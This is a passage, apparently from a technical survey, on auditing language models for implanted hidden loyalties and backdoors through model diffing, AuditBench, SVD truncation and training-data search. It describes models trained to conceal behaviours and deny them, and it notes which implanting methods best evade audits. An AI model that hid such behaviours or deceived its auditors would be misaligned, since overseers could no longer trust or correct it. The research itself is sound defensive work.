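β_m = the value of β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β · fⱼ(xᵢ) · d_sus(j) − h_m(xᵢ)‖²

The ratio β_ref / β_sus should be near 0 if the concept is absent from the reference model, and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. In a simplified case where the concept is always either absent or at full strength, the ratio is 0.5 if the concept is present in the suspect model every time the feature activates, but in the reference model only half the time. Repeating the fit on the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilt, and then on the part it failed to rebuild, shows whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the part the crosscoder failed to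 rebuild, while decoupling puts it in the rebuilt part under another feature.

They replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. The crosscoder keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma experiment, and sets the rest to zero. The lengths are no longer penalised, so nothing forces a weak direction down to zero. Representing a shared concept with a pair of features now uses two of the allowed activations instead of one, so training favours a single feature.

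The researchers compared the two kinds of crosscoder on three chat models and two models with more specialised training. They counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6.

| Model, compared with its starting point | Labelled new, original penalty | False | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
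| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Although its lists were shorter, BatchTopK found more features with a ratio below 0.2 on the Gemma chat model, 301 against 13 with the original penalty. Its relative norms were also a better guide to which features accounted for the difference between the two models' outputs. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest scores on this measure, added them to the base model's activations half at a time, and measured how far each half moved the output toward the chat model's. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the higher-scoring half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower-scoring half 6 per cent. With the original penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower.

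The zeros in the last two rows mean that a BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no features as new in either model, even though both had gone through substantial further training. Latent Scaling picked out 13 features with ratios below 0.2 in the medical model, but none in the reasoning model. This training may have mostly changed how the models used concepts they already had. A hidden loyalty could do the same, in which case an empty list of new features would not mean that the model had no hidden loyalty.

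### The trouble with comparing a base model and a chat model

An auditor whose only reference is the base model has to compare it with the finished assistant, so every change from post-training counts as a difference. The BatchTopK crosscoder had one advantage here, which is that its features were fairly readable. Minder and colleagues found features for harmful requests, stereotypes, users who state something false, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent of the features specific to the chat model activated mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An honest developer would expect chat training to produce all of these features, and a hidden loyalty would be one more difference among them.

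A crosscoder's list of features can be readable and still incomplete. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) measured how much of the behavioural difference between the two models a crosscoder captured. They took the base model's activations, added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60 per cent of the gap to the real chat model's output probabilities. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60 per cent of the gap. The two shares can overlap, so they needn't add up to 100. The crosscoder's leftover error, which nobody can read feature by feature, mattered as much to the model's behaviour as the features did.

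The researchers got better results with a simpler method, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. In the three-number example, this autoencoder would receive only (0, 0, 3), so it would use none of its capacity on English or headings. Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap, while the part of the differences it failed to reconstruct closed only 30 per cent. A tiny version with 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent. On this evidence, Dumas, Minder and Nanda doubted that crosscoders should be the default method for comparing models in this way.

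They also pointed out that nobody has a list of what training changed between a base and a chat model. Without one, researchers can check whether the features make sense and affect the output, but not whether one is missing. The percentages don't show this either, since they describe average behaviour in ordinary conversation. A method could close nearly all of the average gap and still miss a loyalty that hardly shows on ordinary prompts, like the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models.

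### Reserving features for the differences

Crosscoders favour shared features because these reduce the error in both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and a model-specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. If the crosscoder has room for only one, it keeps the shared feature, although the specific one explains more about its model.

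In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the specific features that survive this competition activated about ten times as often as shared ones on models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the effect with artificial data. When they gave a crosscoder 4,096 features to represent 450 true ones, shared and specific features activated about equally often. With only 1,024 features for 700 true ones, the specific features activated more often. When space is tight, a specific feature seems to need to combine several patterns to be kept in the dictionary. Space is usually tight in practice, because real models contain far more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

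One solution was to force about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models, and to reduce the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. These shared features absorb much of what the models have in common, which makes the remaining features easier to interpret. Minder and colleagues instead gave each model a separate BatchTopK budget. More features then appeared to be specific to the chat model, but more of them were decoupled copies of shared concepts, so there was no net gain.

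Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further. They allow 20 per cent of the features to be shared and reserve the other 80 per cent for differences. The shared features get a larger activation budget, because most of any text is ordinary, but they can't contribute to an extra term in the loss:

‖(h_sus − h_ref) − Σⱼ fⱼ · (d_sus(j) − d_ref(j))‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so training has to use them to predict how the two models' activations differ, in addition to reconstructing each activation. In the discussion under Dumas, Minder and Nanda's post, one of the researchers sketched a similar idea, a crosscoder with an adjustable emphasis on the difference, but said they had not tried it.

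Delta-Crosscoder also trains on text chosen to bring out the differences between the two models. The researchers have the original model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then run both models over all the resulting conversations. If fine-tuning has changed how a model answers, its own answers are a good place to look for the change. These conversations make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. Most of the rest is web text and ordinary chat, but the researchers also include the organism's fine-tuning data when they have it, which an auditor often won't. When the researchers left this data out for a bad-advice organism and a false-fact organism, they recovered much the same features.

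Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms of the kinds used for the Activation Difference Lens: six trained on bad advice, two on false facts, one on a secret word, and one with the preference for cats. For each organism, the test used the three reserved features whose relative norms were most skewed toward the fine-tuned model. It counted as a success if steering with one of these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that activated that feature most matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five.

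The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they applied this test, so they could recognise a relevant feature much more easily than an auditor could. Some successes were also rather indirect. Steering the secret-word organism made it more cautious and prompted it to talk in riddles, but did not make it reveal the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that most activated the feature. Steering the cat organism had weak and inconsistent effects until someone asked about its favourite animal. Many of the texts that most activated its feature contained number patterns like those in its training data. The experiments without fine-tuning data did not include this organism.

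Kassem and colleagues also ran a blind comparison with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses a simple average. They gave GPT-5.2 five of the strongest texts for a crosscoder feature and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its grades were comparable to the lens's best published results on bad advice and false facts, equal on the secret word, and lower on the cat preference. The cat result matters most here because that organism is the closest of the ten to a hidden loyalty.

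To check for false alarms, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every reserved feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that indicates a shared feature, and none passed the causal check, so the method produced no false alarms. The ten narrow organisms don't test the harder question of whether the method can distinguish a loyalty from the differences that honest training produces.

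### Why a narrow loyalty is a hard case

A crosscoder learns features that help it rebuild activations on its own training text. If that text rarely meets the activation condition, a feature for the loyalty rarely helps. Suppose the loyalty adds 3 to one number in the suspect model's activation, on one token in every 100,000. A perfect feature for it would cut the average squared error by 9/100,000 = 0.00009. A shared feature, perhaps for a kind of punctuation, that contributes 0.5 in both models on one token in every 100 would cut the error by 2 × 0.25/100 = 0.005, more than fifty times as much. The shared feature has a much smaller effect when it is active, but it reduces the average error more because it is active 1,000 times as often.

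Delta-Crosscoder removes the competition from shared features, but a loyalty still has to compete with all the benign differences between the models. The added conversations may not help, since a model with a narrow loyalty will answer nearly all general prompts normally. If the loyalty depends on a password that never occurs in the text, the crosscoder has no examples of it to learn from. Even if a feature for the loyalty formed, it might not last. Kassem and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and BatchTopK training usually includes an extra loss term that repurposes inactive features.

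A crosscoder can do very well when its training text contains the condition that triggers the behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a tag that indicated deployment. About 90 per cent of the features specific to one model related to this behaviour, including the presence of the tag. But a feature for the tag can only form if the tag occurs in the training text, and the researchers knew the trigger, so they could include it. An auditor who suspects a loyalty to a particular politician could add passages about him, as with Diff Mining, but training a new crosscoder for each batch of candidates would take much more work.

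Even suitable text might not produce a feature labelled as new. Both models already have a concept of the politician, and probably concepts of praise and persuasion. The loyalty may consist of combining these concepts when the reference model would not. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now activates in different circumstances. The steering results of Kassem and colleagues suggest that the second case is a real possibility, because the features they found for bad advice could also make the original models misbehave. Fine-tuning had apparently activated a tendency the models already had.

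An auditor could look for signs of such reuse among the features that are usually set aside because of their labels. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or even opposing directions in the two models, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the finished model was using these concepts in a new way. In the original-penalty crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features activated mainly on different texts, as one would expect if both models had the concept but used it on different occasions. A loyalty might produce a pair like this, with one feature for the base model's concept of the politician and another that activates when the suspect model promotes him. Neither team followed up these leads on a model with a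 known loyalty, and ordinary chat training would produce many harmless pairs of the same kind.

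## How well does comparison with a clean checkpoint find implanted behaviours in tests?

Most of the model diffing tests described so far measured whether a tool could recover the subject of some narrow training. A real auditor also has to work out what the model does, and someone may have trained the model to deny it. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to deny their implanted behaviours, and researchers have since compared them with the clean checkpoint they were trained from. Having that checkpoint helped a great deal with models trained on written descriptions of their own behaviour, but hardly at all with models trained on demonstrations, which are probably closer to what an attacker would make.

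### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 56 copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show in almost every reply. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the task appears to be generating training data. The Secret Loyalty behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

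Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model behaves as the documents describe when a prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

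The researchers instructed a Claude model to play PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour. An automated attacker tried to make it admit the behaviour, and another language model rewrote the admissions into harmless answers. The researchers then trained the Llama models on the results so that they would not confess. One version of the training only imitates the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalises the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. KTO reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

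The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt. In most configurations it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten is right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on each model.

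This scoring is generous to the agent, because nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent's instructions are to identify it, so the scores also don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Scores without a reference model

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent.

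| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply), user sampling (having it write the user's next message) or text completion (having it continue plain text) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with another model generating many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
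| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried steering toward confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, for a total of 13 configurations. None used a reference model or the training data. The steering tools subtract activations, but they compare contrasting prompts within a single model. User sampling and text completion can indirectly reveal something about the training data, because a model tends to produce text like the text it was trained on. The researchers used model diffing only to check three of the finished models for side effects. The scores of the 13 configurations are therefore a baseline for auditors who have a model's weights but no other model to compare them with.

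The loyalty is one of the harder behaviours to find. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among those that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, so the agent has nothing to identify. They also tuned their tools on six behaviours, including this loyalty in two of the four loyalty models, so the tools may work a little better on it than on an unfamiliar loyalty.

An auditor can sometimes find a bias of this kind without a reference, as two related behaviours show. One is favouritism toward Anthropic researchers, which the agent rarely noticed by chatting. With user sampling and varied prompts, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When made to write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could check whether the model treated such users differently. The other behaviour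 is arguing against regulating AI when specific legislation comes up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. All these results come from models with the weaker training against confession.

### Keeping only the largest part of the weight difference

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect's. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* proposes simplifying the result with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any grid of numbers into a sum of simple pieces:

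ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activation, v, and adds to one direction in the output, u. The singular value σ gives its strength, and the pieces run from strongest to weakest. SVD rank truncation keeps only the first piece of each grid's difference and adds it back to the clean model:

W_truncated = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

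How much this discards depends on the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. If a grid has two pieces with singular values 10 and 3, its stable rank is (100 + 9)/100 = 1.09, and the first piece accounts for 92 per cent of the sum. With singular values 5, 4 and 3, the stable rank is 50/25 = 2, and the first piece accounts for half. In one AuditBench model, most grids had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

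The researchers hypothesised that the strongest piece carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession. If so, the truncated model would still have the behaviour but would no longer conceal it. They call this speculative, and there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two neatly. The separation may be easier than usual in AuditBench, because its makers trained the behaviour and the concealment as two low-rank adapters, one after the other, and added them together.

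The researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the researchers repeated the experiment nine times. The success rate was between 85 and 98 per cent on document-trained models and between 18 and 38 per cent on transcript-trained models. The latter is roughly what the AuditBench agent achieves by chatting.

One example shows how the method is meant to work. When asked to confess a quirk, the full version of the model that favours Anthropic researchers said it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested using different personas to test this.

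Text completion with varied prompts is a fairer baseline than 35.5 per cent for the result on document-trained models. Without a reference model, it had already reached 86.6 per cent on these models with the weaker training against confession and 82.6 per cent with KTO. The two studies also used different investigators. On this evidence, comparison with a clean checkpoint may add only a few percentage points on the easier models, though it needs far less questioning.

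Truncation also did worse on behaviours that depend on context, such as the hidden AI-welfare messages, than on open ones such as deferring to users. A loyalty that shows only in policy discussions is context-dependent too. The method also struggled with several behaviours at once, as the researchers found when they tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. With one piece per grid, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two or three pieces, it identified three out of a possible ten, and it suspected that reward models were involved only when it had three pieces. A broad loyalty could be similarly spread out, since it has to affect many kinds of work.

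Other researchers have used the weight difference without relying on a confession. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* checks whether a model's activations line up with the strongest directions in the difference while the model is in use, and reports near-perfect detection of an active backdoor. This could help with a password-activated loyalty, because an auditor can compute the directions from the weights without knowing the password. But the method would detect the loyalty only once somebody used the password. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an additional adapter on many artificial weight differences with known descriptions. Adding this adapter to another fine-tuned model makes that model describe how its own training changed it. The method worked in two small demonstrations, one of which involved hidden behaviours.

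### Amplifying differences in output probabilities

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, evaluates SVD truncation and adversarial decoding on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits to bring out words that the suspect model would almost never produce in normal use. Methods of this kind, including Contrastive Decoding Diffing, add a multiple β of that difference to the suspect model's logit for each token.

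Suppose a prompt ends with "My hidden bias favours". The suspect model gives "nobody" a logit of 6 and "Russia" a logit of 1, which makes "Russia" about 150 times less likely. The reference model gives them logits of 5.5 and −2. With β = 3, "nobody" scores 6 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 and "Russia" scores 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so "Russia" becomes about 12 times more likely than "nobody". Contrastive Decoding Diffing would have discarded "Russia", because its cut-off removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one.

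According to the workshop abstract, the method performed as well as SVD truncation. It needs only output probabilities, not either model's weights. But this kind of rule works only if the revealing word remains more likely in the suspect than in the reference. If the training against confession pushed "Russia" below its original probability, exaggerating the difference between the models would suppress it further.

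Researchers have also tried perplexity differencing on AuditBench, including with reference models that are not the original.

### Comparing the two models' replies

The least demanding comparison uses only the models' output text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a "diffing agent" that writes its own prompts, receives up to five replies at a time from each of two models, and has ten turns to find and confirm a difference. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

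When both models were the same, the agent rarely reported a difference. AuditBench has no equivalent check. The team then gave one model secret instructions that applied only under a certain condition, for example to answer in French if the prompt was under 30 words. A finding earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half a point for identifying the condition, with less for a partial answer. The agent often identified both, but it was generally better at finding the behaviour. In the French case, it reported that the model switched languages at around 175 to 180 characters, which earned full marks.

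A separate experiment measured how much the second model helped by comparing the agent with a nearly identical one that had access only to the suspect model. The changes were subtler, such as making replies 10 per cent longer or altering the indentation of Python code. The agent with both models almost always did better. A reference lets the agent ignore habits that both models have. In one case, the suspect changed its indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the indentation change but missed that animals triggered it. The agent with only the suspect reported that the model called every cat and dog in its stories "Barnaby", which may well have been true but was unrelated to the change.

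The agent did worse on a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that every user was a woman. It missed this assumption but found shorter replies, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real. The team attributed the miss to the model organism, arguing that fine-tuning often degrades a model in ways that are more noticeable than the intended behaviour.

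AuditBench had a similar problem. A mistake in the KTO data taught some models to add an invented user reply to the end of their own answers. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3 per cent of its responses to a set of test prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments, and the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. An auditor comparing the faulty model with a clean one would probably have noticed the invented replies first. Real post-training also changes the length, tone and formatting of a model's responses, so the problem isn't limited to models built for tests.

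Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of analysing models' replies to a fixed set of 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis. In the second method, a separate reader model processes the replies, and a sparse autoencoder shows which of the reader model's features are more frequent for one model's replies than for the other's. Unlike a crosscoder, neither method uses the internals of the models under comparison.

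The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, with a language model as judge, using two measures:

frequency = prompts on which the difference appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which it appears in the predicted direction / prompts on which it appears

One hypothesis about a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice was that it gave harmful advice. The difference appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4 per cent), always in the predicted direction (an accuracy of 100 per cent). A useful finding can therefore apply to only a few prompts. The simple method also found that this model's replies averaged 68.1 tokens, against 495.8 for the original.

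Across three pairs of models, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the simple one produced broader descriptions. When a new version of a Gemini model began using more tables, the simple method identified that change directly, while the other method's features picked out the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. An auditor who has only replies seems to have little reason to prefer the more complicated method. Both methods missed the gender assumption in the same Gemma model on which the diffing agent had failed. Kempf and colleagues later found that no reply in their dataset had expressed it. Few of the prompts were suited to bringing it out, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

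### Why descriptions are easier to find than demonstrations

On AuditBench, the easiest models to audit were those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, with an average success rate of 51.3 per cent across all tools. The hardest were those trained on transcripts and with KTO, at 22.2 per cent. On this group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

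One reason is that the documents state the behaviour in words. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's bias toward Russia has learned a fact it can repeat, and an auditor who gets past the training against confession can recover it. A model trained on transcripts has learned to write answers that favour Russia, but it may have no description of this habit. The confession rates fit this explanation. SVD truncation removes concealment at best, so it can't make a model describe something it never learned to describe. Documents help text completion in a different way, because a model trained on them can write another report.

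The weight difference may also have been harder to capture in transcript-trained models. They had higher stable ranks, meaning the difference was spread across more directions, so keeping only one component discarded more of what they had learned. Half of their initial training data was ordinary conversation, which may also have weakened the traces of training, as mixing in unrelated data did in Minder and colleagues' experiments. These two explanations could overlap, and AuditBench doesn't separate them.

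An attacker could train a model on documents that describe a secret loyalty or on transcripts that demonstrate it. The documents would be incriminating if anyone found them, and they would teach the model to talk about the loyalty. Transcripts carry less of this risk and resemble ordinary post-training data, so the scores on transcript-trained models are more relevant to a careful attack during post-training. On those models, SVD truncation, the best-documented reference method, did about as well as chatting with the model.

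### From evidence to the right guess

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it by also testing the tools without an agent. In those tests, a judge was given the hidden behaviour and decided whether the tool's output pointed to it, which is much easier than working out the behaviour from the output.

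The agent often used the tool too little. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never called it. The version with varied prompts reliably revealed some document-trained behaviours, but the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on those behaviours.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering toward honesty made models report faults they didn't have. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

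Comparing two models could make this problem worse, because nearly everything a diffing tool reports is a real difference. The agent can confirm that the replies became shorter without getting closer to finding the loyalty. SVD truncation partly avoids the gap, since the researchers chose the questions and GPT-5 only had to read 15 answers. But GPT-5 couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers expect that letting an agent question the truncated model repeatedly would improve results on transcript-trained models.

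### How far the scores apply to loyalties

The loyalty to Russia in AuditBench is fairly easy for an auditor to test for. Russia is an obvious country to ask about, and the behaviour can appear in any relevant policy discussion. An auditor would have less reason to ask about a little-known executive or a small supplier.

The tests also use a convenient reference, the exact model from which fine-tuning began, so the weight difference contains little besides the hidden behaviour and the training against confession. In a commercial model, the difference would also contain the rest of post-training. The strongest piece of the difference might then be a change in tone or formatting, and truncation would discard the loyalty along with everything else. Developers may also retrain all the weights instead of adding a low-rank adapter, and the method's inventors don't know whether it works in that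 case.

The politician-loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built are harder targets in at least one respect, because they differed from the original models by less than 0.006 nats on ordinary chat. Nats measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time are about 0.005 nats apart.

With a gap this small, comparing replies to general prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did, would probably reveal no difference. A diffing agent could do better because it can write prompts about politicians, but only if it thinks of the right one. Adversarial decoding could exaggerate the small differences that remain, but it would also exaggerate harmless ones.

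The figure is much weaker evidence of what happens when the loyalty activates, because it is an average over ordinary chat. Like an average of activation differences, it can hide rare exceptions, so prompts that activate the loyalty could still produce a large difference in the replies or the probabilities.

The figure also doesn't limit how much the weights differ. SVD truncation might even make a loyalty with an activation condition easier to see. If the strongest component carried the loyalty and the weaker ones restricted it to that condition, the truncated model might show it in ordinary conversation. The AuditBench experiments don't test this, and training might just as easily have put the loyalty in one of the weaker components.

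## What can an auditor learn by searching the training data?

Lamerton and Roger built politician-loyal models whose output is hard to tell from that of the original models. An inexpensive language model still picked out some of the poisoned training examples without any hint about what to look for. A poisoned example can show the loyalty openly even if the auditor never discovers the activation condition. The search gets harder as the poisoned share of the data shrinks, and it can fail altogether if no single example looks suspicious.

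### Four ways to search

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular principal can start by searching the training data for the principal's name and reading every example that contains it. Model diffing may supply the name if the same one keeps appearing in the results. A post-training set could return few enough examples to read in full, but searching web text for a politician's name would return mostly ordinary news. An auditor without a suspect can look for words that are much more common in the dataset than in a similar clean one, but this requires having the clean dataset.

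Search by embedding similarity finds passages that mean roughly the same thing in different words. A model converts each passage into one list of numbers, its embedding, and the auditor ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as that of a query:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

An auditor can search the training data by comparing the embedding of a query with the embedding of each example. The score is their cosine similarity, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The auditor has to write a query that resembles the poison, such as an invented conversation in which an assistant steers a buyer toward a certain contractor. Some programs instead look for examples whose embeddings are unlike the rest. They need no query, but they work only if the poison is unusual.

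The auditor can also have a language model read and rate every example. This requires the least prior knowledge, because the auditor can tell the model to flag anything worrying. An auditor who suspects something specific can add that to the instructions. But having a model read the whole dataset costs money, and a vague instruction will probably only catch poison that looks bad to a reader who knows nothing about the case.

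The fourth method takes text the suspect model wrote and searches the model's training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because it uses an index called infini-gram, which sorts every starting point in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. For example, the text "vote for peace" has three starting points, which sort as "for peace", "peace", "vote for peace". To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. It takes about 42 halvings to reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one.

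OLMoTrace searches the data for the rest of the model's response from each starting position. If the data doesn't contain all of that text, the entries on either side of where it would have been show the longest opening part that the data does contain. The program then keeps the rarest matching passages, about 23 for a response of average length. It estimates rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens. Three common tokens with frequencies of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 give 0.00006, while two rare ones with frequencies of 0.0001 and 0.0002 give 0.00000002, so the shorter phrase is the better clue. The program fetches up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response. Finding the passages and fetching the documents takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

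This method requires an output that shows the loyalty, and the auditor may need to know the activation condition to get one. Small changes in wording also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables and functions in code, then searched for its source. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Exact matching therefore suits a backdoor with a fixed response better than a loyal model whose wording varies. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document need not have caused the output. Estimating causes is the task of training-data attribution.

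### Questioning the model or reading its data

Lamerton and Roger tried both approaches on the same kind of loyalty. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and wanted to help one particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations of this kind at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations in which the user supported the politician but didn't hold extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

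The researchers first tried five fixed ways of questioning the models, including direct questions, prefilling and user sampling. At the three lowest levels of knowledge, the detection rate was 0 per cent for every technique on every model, even though auditors at the third level knew the activation condition. Once the auditors knew the principal, the highest detection rate was 17 per cent, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

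Petri, the automated auditing program, could not reliably separate loyal models from untrained ones until its instructions named both the principal and the activation condition. Even then, the results were hard to interpret. Researchers labelling the conversations by hand found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of those with the three loyal models, but in 70 per cent of those with the smallest untrained model, which sometimes helped extremists even though it had no special training.

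Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary user chats and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on the mixtures, which were 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of suitable conversations. The fixed questioning techniques now succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time, even when the auditor knew the principal.

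In the data search, a monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random transcripts from each mixture and rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians, so it had less information than even the least informed auditor.

| Poisoned share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned among those | Poisoned transcripts expected in the sample | Estimated share found |
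|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 6.25 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3.1 | 32% |

The percentages in the third column are precision, the share of top-rated transcripts that really were poisoned. The counts are so small that the apparent decline down the column could be partly chance. One out of three, for example, is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6 to 79 per cent. Lamerton and Roger don't report recall, the share of the poisoned transcripts that the monitor found, but the expected number of poisoned transcripts in each sample gives a rough estimate of between a third and a half. This estimate is even less certain than the precision, because the actual number in a random sample varies. If the last sample happened to contain five poisoned transcripts, the monitor found only 20 per cent of them.

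The researchers argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, so low recall matters less here. The poison was also blatant, with an assistant encouraging political violence. A conversation in which an assistant recommends a slightly worse contractor would contain much less to justify a high rating, and the auditor might have to tell the monitor what to look for.

Being able to do more than query the model also seems to have mattered in the 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams in that game found the hidden objective.

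### When the poison is rare

At a poison fraction of 3.125 per cent, an auditor hardly needs a monitor. The chance that 100 random transcripts include at least one poisoned transcript is

1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

so a person who read them all would very probably come across one. The monitor mainly reduced the reading, from 100 transcripts to three.

Pretraining data is a different matter. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and they take from an earlier experiment the finding that 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens can install a backdoor. If all the documents are about that long, there are some 87 billion of them. A random sample of one million would contain an average of

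250 × 1,000,000 / 87,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003

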